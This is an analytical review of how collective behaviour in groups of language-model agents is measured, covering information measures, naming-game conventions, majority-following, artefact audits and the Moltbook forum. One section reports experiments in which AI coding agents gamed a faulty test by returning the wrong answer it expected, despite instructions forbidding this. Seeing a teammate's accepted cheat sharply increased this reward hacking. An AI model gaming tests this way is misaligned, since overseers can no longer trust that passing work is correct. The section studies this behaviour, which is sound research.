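*Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (Liardi, Sas and colleagues, 2025) uses a system simple enough to solve with equations, unlike a flock, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The agents are random walkers on a line, each moved by its own noise, with springs connecting neighbours. The experimenter can strengthen or remove the springs.

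Without springs, no walker affects any other, yet the centre of mass still has a positive Ψ. Their formulas give a Ψ of about 0.29 bits for ten unconnected walkers when predicting step 3 from step 2. The centre of mass itself drifts like a walker, so its current position predicts its next one much better than any single walker's position does. Liardi, Sas and colleagues suggest calling such a variable "statistically autonomous".

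The correction for shared information raises the walkers' score further, from 0.29 to about 0.74 bits, even though their contributions are separate. The fish's corrected score of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the fish were responding to one another.

Stronger springs should presumably mean more collective behaviour. The measures disagree about this too:

| Measure | Effect of stronger springs |
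|---|---|
| Transfer entropy: how much one walker's past helps to predict another, beyond the other's own past | Rises |
| Integrated information: how well two walkers together predict their joint future, beyond each predicting its own | Rises over short times, falls over longer ones |
| The same, with the centre of mass in place of one walker | Falls |
| Ψ for the centre of mass | Falls |
| Synergy between two walkers about their joint future, as a share of all their information | Falls |

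The springs' forces cancel out across the whole group, so they do not change how well the centre of mass predicts itself. They do make each walker a better predictor of the centre of mass, and Ψ falls because it subtracts the information each walker provides. Liardi, Sas and colleagues conclude that a positive Ψ can indicate emergence or autonomy, but that its size does not show how much of either there is. Ψ therefore cannot be used to show that one flock is twice as emergent as another.

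The synergy result has a different cause. Springs make the walkers' positions more alike over time, and this redundancy hides the effect of the interaction. When Liardi, Sas and colleagues restarted two walkers from unrelated positions, the share of synergy rose with spring strength, at least over short times. Intervening on a system can therefore reverse the result of a measure that otherwise relies only on passive observation.

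### Macro variable and time lag

Changing the macro variable can change the score even when the agents stay the same. If V is the parity of the identical pair instead of its shared action, V is always "same". A constant has no uncertainty to reduce, so all the terms are zero and Ψ changes from −1 to 0.

The parity pair is just as sensitive:

| Macro variable for the parity pair | Ψ |
|---|---|
| Parity | +1 bit |
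| Number of agents going left | +1 bit |
| Whether both agents go left | +0.07 bits |
| Agent 1's action | 0 |

The number going left works as well as parity because it determines the parity. Zero or two means "same", and one means "different". Someone who recorded only whether both went left would miss nearly all of the effect.

Rosas and colleagues proved that an emergent variable exists only where the agents have synergy. The identical pair has no synergy, so no choice of V could give it a positive Ψ. Neither of its scores, −1 and 0, shows emergence, and the difference between them is not meaningful.

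In field data, an analyst may mix the two levels without knowing it. Liardi, Sas and colleagues give the example of scalp electrodes, each of which can pick up an average of the signals around it, so a variable treated as a part is already a macro variable. In their model, replacing one walker with the centre of mass was enough to reverse the effect of stronger springs on integrated information.

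The time lag also affects the result. For the ten unconnected walkers, Ψ is 0.29 bits when step 2 is used to predict step 3, but about 0.01 bits when it is used to predict step 12. With two connected walkers, stronger springs give higher integrated information up to about step 7 and lower integrated information after that. Measuring a fall in entropy involves no such lag, since it compares the spread of states at two moments without tracking which state led to which. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to state the lag and report at least one alternative.

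### Redundancy rules that cannot be reconciled

For the identical and parity pairs, every redundancy rule that keeps all the amounts non-negative gives the same synergy. The rules give different results for the two agents that repeat their own first action forever without perceiving each other. Their joint next action is like the record of two separate coin tosses, so Williams and Beer's rule and minimum mutual information give 1 bit of synergy, as much as in the parity pair. A rule that assigns no redundancy to independent agents gives 0.

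Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. They trace much of the disagreement to this case, where the target is a pair of actions. Each agent seems to have information about only its own half of the pair, but that intuition depends on how the target is labelled. If the four joint actions are labelled A, B, C and D instead, the target has no halves. Most people want a measure of information not to depend on labels, which weakens the case for the intuition.

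A better rule will not remove the conflict. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that three ordinary properties of information cannot all hold in a decomposition:

- No amount is negative.
- Relabelling the outcomes changes nothing.
- Information about a two-part target equals the information about one part, plus the information about the other once the first is known. This is the chain rule.

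The two agents that repeat themselves show the problem. We can describe their next joint action by what agent 1 does and whether the agents match. If we take agent 1's action first, agent 2 provides no information about it, so the agents share none. Once that action is known, agent 1 provides no further information about the match, so they again share none, and the redundancy is 0.

When the facts are taken in the other order, neither agent's action alone reveals whether they will match, so the agents share no information about that. Once the match is known, either agent's action reveals what agent 1 will do, so they share 1 bit. The redundancy of the same two agents about the same target is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending only on which fact comes first. Synergy is then also 0 or 1 bit.

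Sas and colleagues say that the rules tend to give qualitatively similar results on real data. Such agreement is informative only if the rules could have disagreed. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl checked the results from Williams and Beer's rule against minimum mutual information, but both rules assign a full bit of synergy to the two non-interacting agents. Riedl and Rosas now recommend a stricter check, using a second rule "from a different family, able to disagree with the first".

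### Short records

Estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high, because a few chance coincidences look like a pattern. For two unrelated variables with a and b possible values, the average error over N observations is roughly

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

Suppose each agent's action has two values and the record contains 20 transitions. A pair of agents then has four possible joint actions at each step, so its estimated predictive information is about 9/(40 × 0.69) ≈ 0.32 bits too high. The single agents' information is also overestimated, but by less, so the synergy estimate is roughly 0.2 bits too high.

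The same error lowers Ψ. With ten agents and a two-valued macro variable, Ψ adds one inflated term and subtracts ten others, so it comes out about 0.32 bits too low. A short record of ten agents acting at random could therefore give positive synergy and a negative Ψ, even though neither reflects a real effect.

Finer categories make the problem worse. With three values per agent instead of two, an analyst needs about seven times as many observations to keep the error in the pair's predictive information the same. Riedl mainly used two categories for this reason, and added half an imaginary observation to every possible combination so that none was empty. This reduces the inflation, but in very short games there are almost as many imaginary observations as real ones. With two categories, a pair of agents has 16 combinations of present and next joint actions, so the method adds eight imaginary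 observations to the nine real transitions in a ten-round game. Riedl's comparisons with shuffled games are safer than the raw scores, because the shuffled games are just as short and have much the same error.

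## What group behaviour has been measured in experiments with language-model agents?

Most experiments with language-model agents, though not Riedl's number-guessing game, use simpler measures than synergy or Ψ. Researchers usually count how many agents give the same answer or break the same rule, then change what the agents see to find out why. Three lines of work cover how groups settle on a shared name, how agents follow a majority, and how cheating spreads among them.

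### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, which earlier researchers had run both as a computer model and with people. At each step, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its own choices, its partners' choices and the points from its last five rounds. The program shuffles the list of letters every time so that no letter benefits from its position.

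The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" without mentioning a population, and agents earn rewards only for agreeing with their current partner. The whole population still settled on a single letter, which Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention. Three of the four models did this by about the fifteenth population round, a unit of time that grows with group size. Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, took longer. Agreement also formed among 200 agents, and when agents had 26 letters to choose from.

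Some letters won more often than others. This is expected if the model already prefers a letter, and when agents could use the full alphabet, they nearly always settled on A. But some letters also won more often when agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. By an agent's third round, it chose M 56.3% of the time, because the model responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped.

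| The agent's first two rounds | Chance of choosing M next, if "this letter" is M | Chance of choosing Q next, if "this letter" is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on this letter twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Failed to match, then matched on this letter | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched on the other letter, then met a partner who chose this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed twice, and the latest partner chose this letter | 84.8% | 45.1% |

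The last row has the largest difference. An agent that has failed twice usually follows its latest partner to M, but follows a partner to Q less than half the time. Each such choice makes M slightly more common, so later agents meet and match on M more often.

The agents are therefore unbiased only when they have no memory. Each agent already responds asymmetrically to particular histories, and a tester could find this in a single agent by supplying invented histories. Interaction between agents generates such histories and lets a small asymmetry accumulate until one letter dominates. A safety test that asks one model one question, with no history, would miss the asymmetry.

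### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They filled every agent's memory with successful rounds using one letter and added agents that always chose the other. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched.

The share of committed agents needed to replace a letter varied widely. In one population of Llama 3 70B agents, 2% was enough, or about one agent in 48, while Llama 2 70B could need 67%. Replacing a letter that tended to win took more committed agents than replacing one that tended to lose. Llama 3.1 70B populations even abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

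Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%. The model results do not give a single comparable figure, because the Llama 3 runs used larger populations, shorter memories and a different time limit from the others. They do show that a convention that looks completely stable can end after a small push, or without one.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). First, they found that the experiment's code included a pruning rule from the classic computer model of the naming game, in which two agents that match delete every other name from their lists. They argued that this rule makes further matches on the same name likely, whatever the language model does.

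Their second objection is that the models may have read about such games in training. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the game would converge. The apparent emergence could therefore come from models repeating published results.

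*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defended pruning as part of the standard design and said that pruning does not explain how pairs that have settled on different names end up agreeing. On training data, it argued that models' predictions of convergence referred to a game between two players. When several models were asked whether the game involved one opponent or a population, they all answered one opponent. The reply also argued that agents following a memorised script would ignore a committed minority, whereas the agents in the experiment adopted the minority's name.

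A later experiment answers the pruning objection better than the reply does. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) specify that each agent in a two-name game remembers only its five most recent rounds. Both names remain available throughout. Nearly all the populations still reached agreement, so agreement does not require pruning.

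The question about opponents is weaker evidence, because the prompt already describes Player 1 as playing with Player 2. The answers show that the models took the prompt literally, but they don't rule out that the models used what they had learned about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg's questions have a similar weakness, because a model that names a theory when asked may not use it when it only has to pick a letter.

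A simple calculation supports the reply more strongly. Suppose agents choose between two letters, Q and M, keeping their letter after a match and switching after a failure, as nearly all Llama 3.1 agents do in their second round. When an agent with Q meets one with M, they exchange letters, so the number of agents holding each letter never changes. A population that starts with 12 of each therefore stays evenly split. Repeating successful choices is not enough to produce a convention, and the result depends on how agents respond to longer and more mixed histories.

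The results with committed minorities show that the agents weren't following a fixed script, but they could still have been following a flexible habit learned in training. A model might have learned to copy its recent partners, and agents with that habit would both form a convention and give way to a persistent minority. Barrie and Törnberg are right that nobody can rule this out without control over the training data. But such a habit describes how one agent behaves, and doesn't specify which letter the group will settle on or how many committed agents it takes to overturn that choice.

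### Emergence from local incentives

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues define it strictly, while accepting that many researchers use it more loosely. Under their definition, global coordination is emergent if it results from purely local incentives, without any central institution. This excludes experiments that reward the whole group for agreeing or that tell agents the group's aggregate state.

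The naming game meets this definition because each agent earns points only with its current partner and has access only to its own rounds. Riedl's guessing game does not, because its agents share a target and receive feedback on whether the group's total was too high or too low.

A convention can be emergent even if the agents learned their habits from textbooks, because the definition doesn't require those habits to be new. Reynolds's rules can likewise produce an emergent flock, although he wrote them by hand. But if the agents' habits did come from textbooks, that would undermine the claim that the convention arose "spontaneously", and any claim that the experiment reveals how societies form conventions in general.

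### What happens when the population grows

The original naming game experiments used four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Flint and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 again, along with GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All of these models are now old, so the experiments do not show how current models would play.

The 2026 study also changed the method. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have 1,365 histories. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then used these stored probabilities to simulate the populations. This took so little compute that they could simulate thousands of agents, and the results were close to those from live models.

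In tests of eleven word pairs, many of them socially sensitive, interaction between agents could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or reverse one. The standard computer model, in which each agent has a fixed preference, reproduces only the strengthening effect. Populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 tended to settle on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations tended to settle on "his", although single agents of the four models had nearly identical preferences for this pair.

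Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100, and effectively all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one. The population size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

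Group size can also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A test on one agent or a pair would have predicted the wrong word for a larger group.

### One number for following the majority

In a second line of work, each agent sees every other agent's choice. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave half the agents the opinion "k" and half "z". Their program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and prompted it to say which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, received no reward and did not see their own previous opinion. The program sometimes swapped the labels to cancel out any preference for a letter.

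This experiment measures how strongly agents respond to a macro variable when they can see it. The variable is the group's lean, m, which is the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. If thirty agents hold the first opinion and twenty hold the second, m is 0.2. Full agreement gives 1 or −1. The experiment does not test for emergence under the strict definition, because the prompt includes the state of the whole group.

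For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. With thirty agents against twenty, it joins the majority 60% of the time if β is 1 and 77% of the time if β is 3. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest.

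Two thresholds follow from the formula:

- **A lasting majority needs β above 1.** If the group has a small lean m, agents who choose again will have an average lean of about βm. With β at 0.8, a lean of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 and dies out. With β at 1.5 it grows to about 0.15, and continues to grow.
- **Full agreement needs β above about ½ ln N**, where N is the number of agents. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a large group, somebody is nearly always dissenting unless β is high enough to keep the expected number of dissenters below one.

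The second threshold rises from about 2.0 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, and it eventually dropped below the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues found that this happened at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. When they started with 150 Llama agents and split the group by opinion whenever it failed to agree, the agents ended up in smaller groups that stayed together.

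The results for the largest groups rest on little data, because De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents. They compare the group-size limits with Dunbar's number, the estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 300 relationships, but maintaining relationships is very different from the agents' task of reading a list and choosing a letter. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo's caution that the study shows only "a basic ingredient" of cooperation. The study did not test whether agents could carry out a complicated job as a team.

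### Is there still a size limit?

All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the limits do not seem to hold for newer ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) used the same prompt with six models, including two from 2026.

| Model | Limit found by De Marzo and colleagues | Limit found by Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Llama 3.3 70B for Itkin) | About 30 | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
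| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | Not tested | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | None |

The two columns use different thresholds. Itkin looks for the group size at which β falls below 1 and even a lasting majority disappears, while De Marzo and colleagues require full agreement. DeepSeek-chat's β stayed at about 1.9 for every group size, so it has no limit by Itkin's threshold, but its limit would be only about 45 agents by the other. In larger groups, the formula predicts that about 97% of the agents would support one opinion at any moment, with different agents dissenting over time. The choice of threshold matters less for GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, since both followed the majority almost perfectly at every size.

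Itkin also tested why the older models have a limit by giving GPT-4o the totals for each opinion as well as the list. β then stopped falling and the limit disappeared. Itkin concludes that the limit comes from reading a long list rather than from group dynamics. But GPT-4o did not get worse with longer lists when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues also found little decline in simple counting tests. A better explanation may be that the model can count the list but does not do so reliably unless the prompt asks it to. Either way, an engineer could remove the limit by adding one line to the prompt, so the limit is weak evidence of how large a society of agents can be.

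De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a similar change with nine other models. They tested three of these, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew.

### When the majority overrides a preference

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues replaced the meaningless letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They added a bias h to the formula:

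P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

An agent with h = 0.2 prefers the first opinion, and chooses at random only when 60% of the group holds the other one. If β is high and h is small, a group can keep an opinion its members would otherwise reject. At β = 2, this can happen when h is below about 0.27.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to gender self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, nearly every run ended with all 50 supporting it. Groups choosing between the energy sources returned to renewable energy from any starting point, because the bias towards it was too strong. The researchers calculated that a large enough initial majority could keep a group on an opinion it would otherwise abandon for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma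 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Simulations on a sample of pairs matched these predictions well.

A temporary push can have the same effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed those 35. On the question of gender and sex, the group kept the position the added agents had moved it to. On energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

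The researchers call these stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that a group has ended up against its own usual preference. Such a group has not necessarily moved away from human values, and if its usual preference were harmful, the same pressure could improve its position. The agents had no arguments, evidence or memory to weigh against the majority. Rewording the prompt could move a pair of opinions from one category to the other, so the percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

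### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and recorded the predictions and methods in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played, and 16,129 of these used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

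Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

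Vaid's results for GPT-5.6 Luna include:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, with an empty record and without that sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 84 of 84 (100%) |
| Saw the same cheat as its own earlier accepted attempt | 72 of 84 (86%) |
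| Saw an accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 59 of 172 (34%) |

Vaid reports that 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and concludes that cheating emerged spontaneously. But the sentence about acceptance in the instructions had much the same effect on agents working alone, so the first cheats were a response to the instructions and not to the group.

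The spread of cheating between agents is a stronger finding. In the teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a cheat was more likely to appear in the record if the problem was easy to cheat on. Another experiment avoided this bias by planting the record. With one accepted cheat added to the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's share went from 17% to 58%.

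Vaid thinks agents treat the word "accepted" as permission, and the audit note cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports this. The record also gives agents a working method when every honest solution fails, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. Having a teammate matters less than either factor, since agents copied the cheat nearly as often when it was presented as their own earlier work. Much of the effect therefore comes from the contents of the prompt and doesn't require a teammate.

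### Networks of 256 agents

The network experiment is closer to emergence, because most of the cheats that agents saw came from other live agents. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous, unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

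The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it cannot account for most of the first 11%, which is about 21 of the live agents in one network. Some agents evidently began to cheat by themselves, so cheating spread through the network from many starting points. They did so perhaps because they had seen honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

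The choice of problem mattered just as much. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though each network also had a planted cheater. Two problems are too few to estimate how often cheating would spread through a network of this kind.

Cheating carried over to new tasks mainly through an agent's own conversation history. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for their first problem, 70% cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty.

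Warnings from honest agents made other agents less likely to copy a cheat, but had much less effect once the system had accepted it. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had accepted.

Apart from GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, these models are far closer to the current ones than those in the naming game. All the OpenAI models Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for all of Anthropic's models, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

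## How can a real group effect be told from an artefact of the experiment?

A result seen in a group of agents may be an artefact, produced by the set-up of the experiment or the bias of a single model rather than by the group. For example, much of the copying in Vaid's experiments did not need a teammate. The dispute over the naming game was about whether one experiment's result was an artefact, and a recent audit looked for artefacts across the field.

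### An audit of 576 simulations

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* covers 576 language-model agent simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles. The percentages below leave out studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, character or role | 85.4% |
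| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher fixed in advance | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The instructions do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1% |

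91.1% of the studies break at least one principle, and only 14 meet all six. To test unawareness, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked what the experiment was and how it should turn out. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot. The auditors take this as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the rise may come from the different sample.

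A study can count towards the 91.1% figure even if its results are not artefacts. For example, a study breaks the realism principle if it compares its agents only with a theoretical model, but that comparison has no effect on what the agents did. The figures for minimal control are uncertain because the six language models that judged the prompts disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%.

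The auditors also reran five experiments with changes to the design, which is better evidence.

| Experiment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | "Balanced" groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
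| Passing a message along a chain | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message changed faster |
| Following the herd | A discussion replaced a summary of the others' answers | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents met and talked instead of seeing friend counts | A few agents still gained far more friends than the rest |

The fake-news result is the clearest example. Removing one instruction cut belief by about two-fifths, so much of the original effect came from the prompt. A third of the agents still believed the story without that instruction.

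The herd result is harder to interpret. The original agents received exact totals, while the new agents had to work out the majority view from a conversation. The new agents may have followed the majority less because they were less sure what it was.

The result for friends and enemies needs to be compared with chance. A group of three counts as balanced if all are friends, if all are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. If every tie were mutual and decided by a coin toss, five of the eight patterns would be balanced, or 62.5%. The original 60.7% would then show no tendency towards balance, and the rerun would show a tendency away from it. That fits the auditors' observation that agents with two friends who were enemies of each other usually kept both friendships. If two agents can hold different opinions of each other, the chance figure is much lower and the original result is stronger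 evidence of a tendency towards balance.

### Do the same rules suit studies of AI?

The audit's scope is inconsistent. It includes studies of whether human social behaviour arises spontaneously in language models, which it calls "a property of the AI itself", but later excludes studies of whether a machine collective shows a particular behaviour.

Some of the principles apply to any claim about a group. Researchers can't credit a result to the group if the agents never affected one another, or call it spontaneous if the prompt asked for it. Realism matters only when researchers claim to have learned something about people. Following the profile principle could even mislead them, because a company that runs 256 copies of one model needs to know what identical copies do together. Vaid's networks would have been less useful to such a company if every agent had been given an invented biography.

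Whether agents must be unaware that they are being tested is a more difficult question. An agent that recognises a coordination game in a test may also recognise one in deployment, in which case that recognition is part of the behaviour under study. It distorts the result only if agents behave differently in the test than they would in deployment.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that such societies deserve study in their own right, not as simulations of people. They set four requirements for a society: agents with objectives of their own, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population with lasting interactions. A coding team with a planner and a reviewer fails the first because its members serve a single goal. In their view, no existing system meets all four. Meeting them would not rule out an artefact, because the system's behaviour could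 still come from the tendencies of one model.

### Starting groups from different averages

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, replaces the checklist with a measurement. Each agent rates its agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. Yang first measures the coupling gain, γ, which is how far an agent's rating moves when a neighbour's stated rating changes. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a γ of 0.43, so its rating moves 4.3 points when its neighbour's moves 10. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest gain of the five main models, at 0.15. Agents responded about as much to an impersonal number as to a neighbour's opinion, so the gain measures response to evidence in general rather than to social influence specifically.

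Agents that end up agreeing may have influenced one another, or each may have moved to the answer its model already favoured. To separate these explanations, Yang proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the model for its opinion outside any group. This is its prior, p.
2. Start several groups at different average opinions, m₀.
3. Let the agents exchange opinions for several rounds, and record each group's final average, m.
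4. Fit a straight line that predicts the final averages from the initial ones.

A slope near 1 means the groups kept their starting averages, as they would if the agents simply averaged their opinions. A slope near 0 means every group ended with the same average wherever it started, which points to the model's prior.

The reasoning rests on a simple model of opinion change. At each round, an agent's new opinion combines its neighbours' average with weight γ, the prior with weight η, and its own starting opinion with the remaining weight. Once the group has settled, its average satisfies

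m = γm + ηp + (1 − γ − η)m₀

provided that every agent has the same total influence. Solving for m gives

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp, where κ = η / (1 − γ)

so the slope is 1 − κ. The average shift from start to finish, which Yang calls the bias, is κ(p − m₀). Suppose γ is 0.4, η is 0.3 and the prior is 0. Then κ is 0.5, and groups that start at 20, 50 and 80 end at 10, 25 and 40. The slope is 0.5, so the prior has pulled each group halfway.

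Yang tried this on debatable claims and on settled facts. The table gives the bias in points.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, groups of all four models stayed close to their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents rejected it wherever they started. Claude's slope was −0.07, and its prior of about 2 predicts a bias of −46, almost exactly the bias Yang measured. Gemini groups stayed at their starting average even on this claim.

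The flat-Earth answer is at the end of the scale, where opinions can move in only one direction, so Yang added facts with answers in the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface covered by water (71%). Groups of Qwen3.7 Max agents rose to the right answer when they started at 15 and fell to it when they started at 90, for a slope of 0. DeepSeek and Gemini had slopes of about 1 on this fact.

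In 2023, Chuang and colleagues attributed agreement among agents to an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang's results suggest that this explanation applies only to some models on some questions.

Yang labels a slope near 1 "real" and a slope near 0 an "artifact", but these labels can mislead. A slope near 0 can come from a group whose members all know that the Earth is round. Their agreement is perfectly valid, but each agent would have given the same answer alone. A slope of 1 doesn't show that agents influenced one another, because if they all ignored their neighbours and never changed their opinions, every group would keep its starting average exactly. Researchers also need to check that the opinions drew closer together.

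That check matters for Yang's own models. In groups of six that argued in prose, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents converged, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents stayed far apart. The pairwise measure, coupling gain with one neighbour, ranked the models backwards, with DeepSeek highest. A second measure, how far an agent moves when it faces a whole group arguing in prose, predicted the outcome much better. Across 16 models, its correlation with the final spread of opinions was −0.70. The groups had only six to ten members, so neither measure has yet been shown to predict how large populations behave.

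### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion called "Crustafarianism" and to be inventing a private language. But a security flaw let people post as any agent, so a person could have written a post that seemed to come from an agent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by people. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of six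 widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

However, the timing score can misclassify agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, scores about 0.71, which is too high to count as autonomous. Moltbook also shut down for about 44 hours during the study, which could make a regular agent look human-influenced. An agent with nineteen gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 hours would score about 1.5 unless the analyst removed the long gap first. Li found no link between the timing score and signs of prompting in the posts, such as promotional language. The 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate, but the study still gives good reason to doubt that the famous posts were spontaneous.

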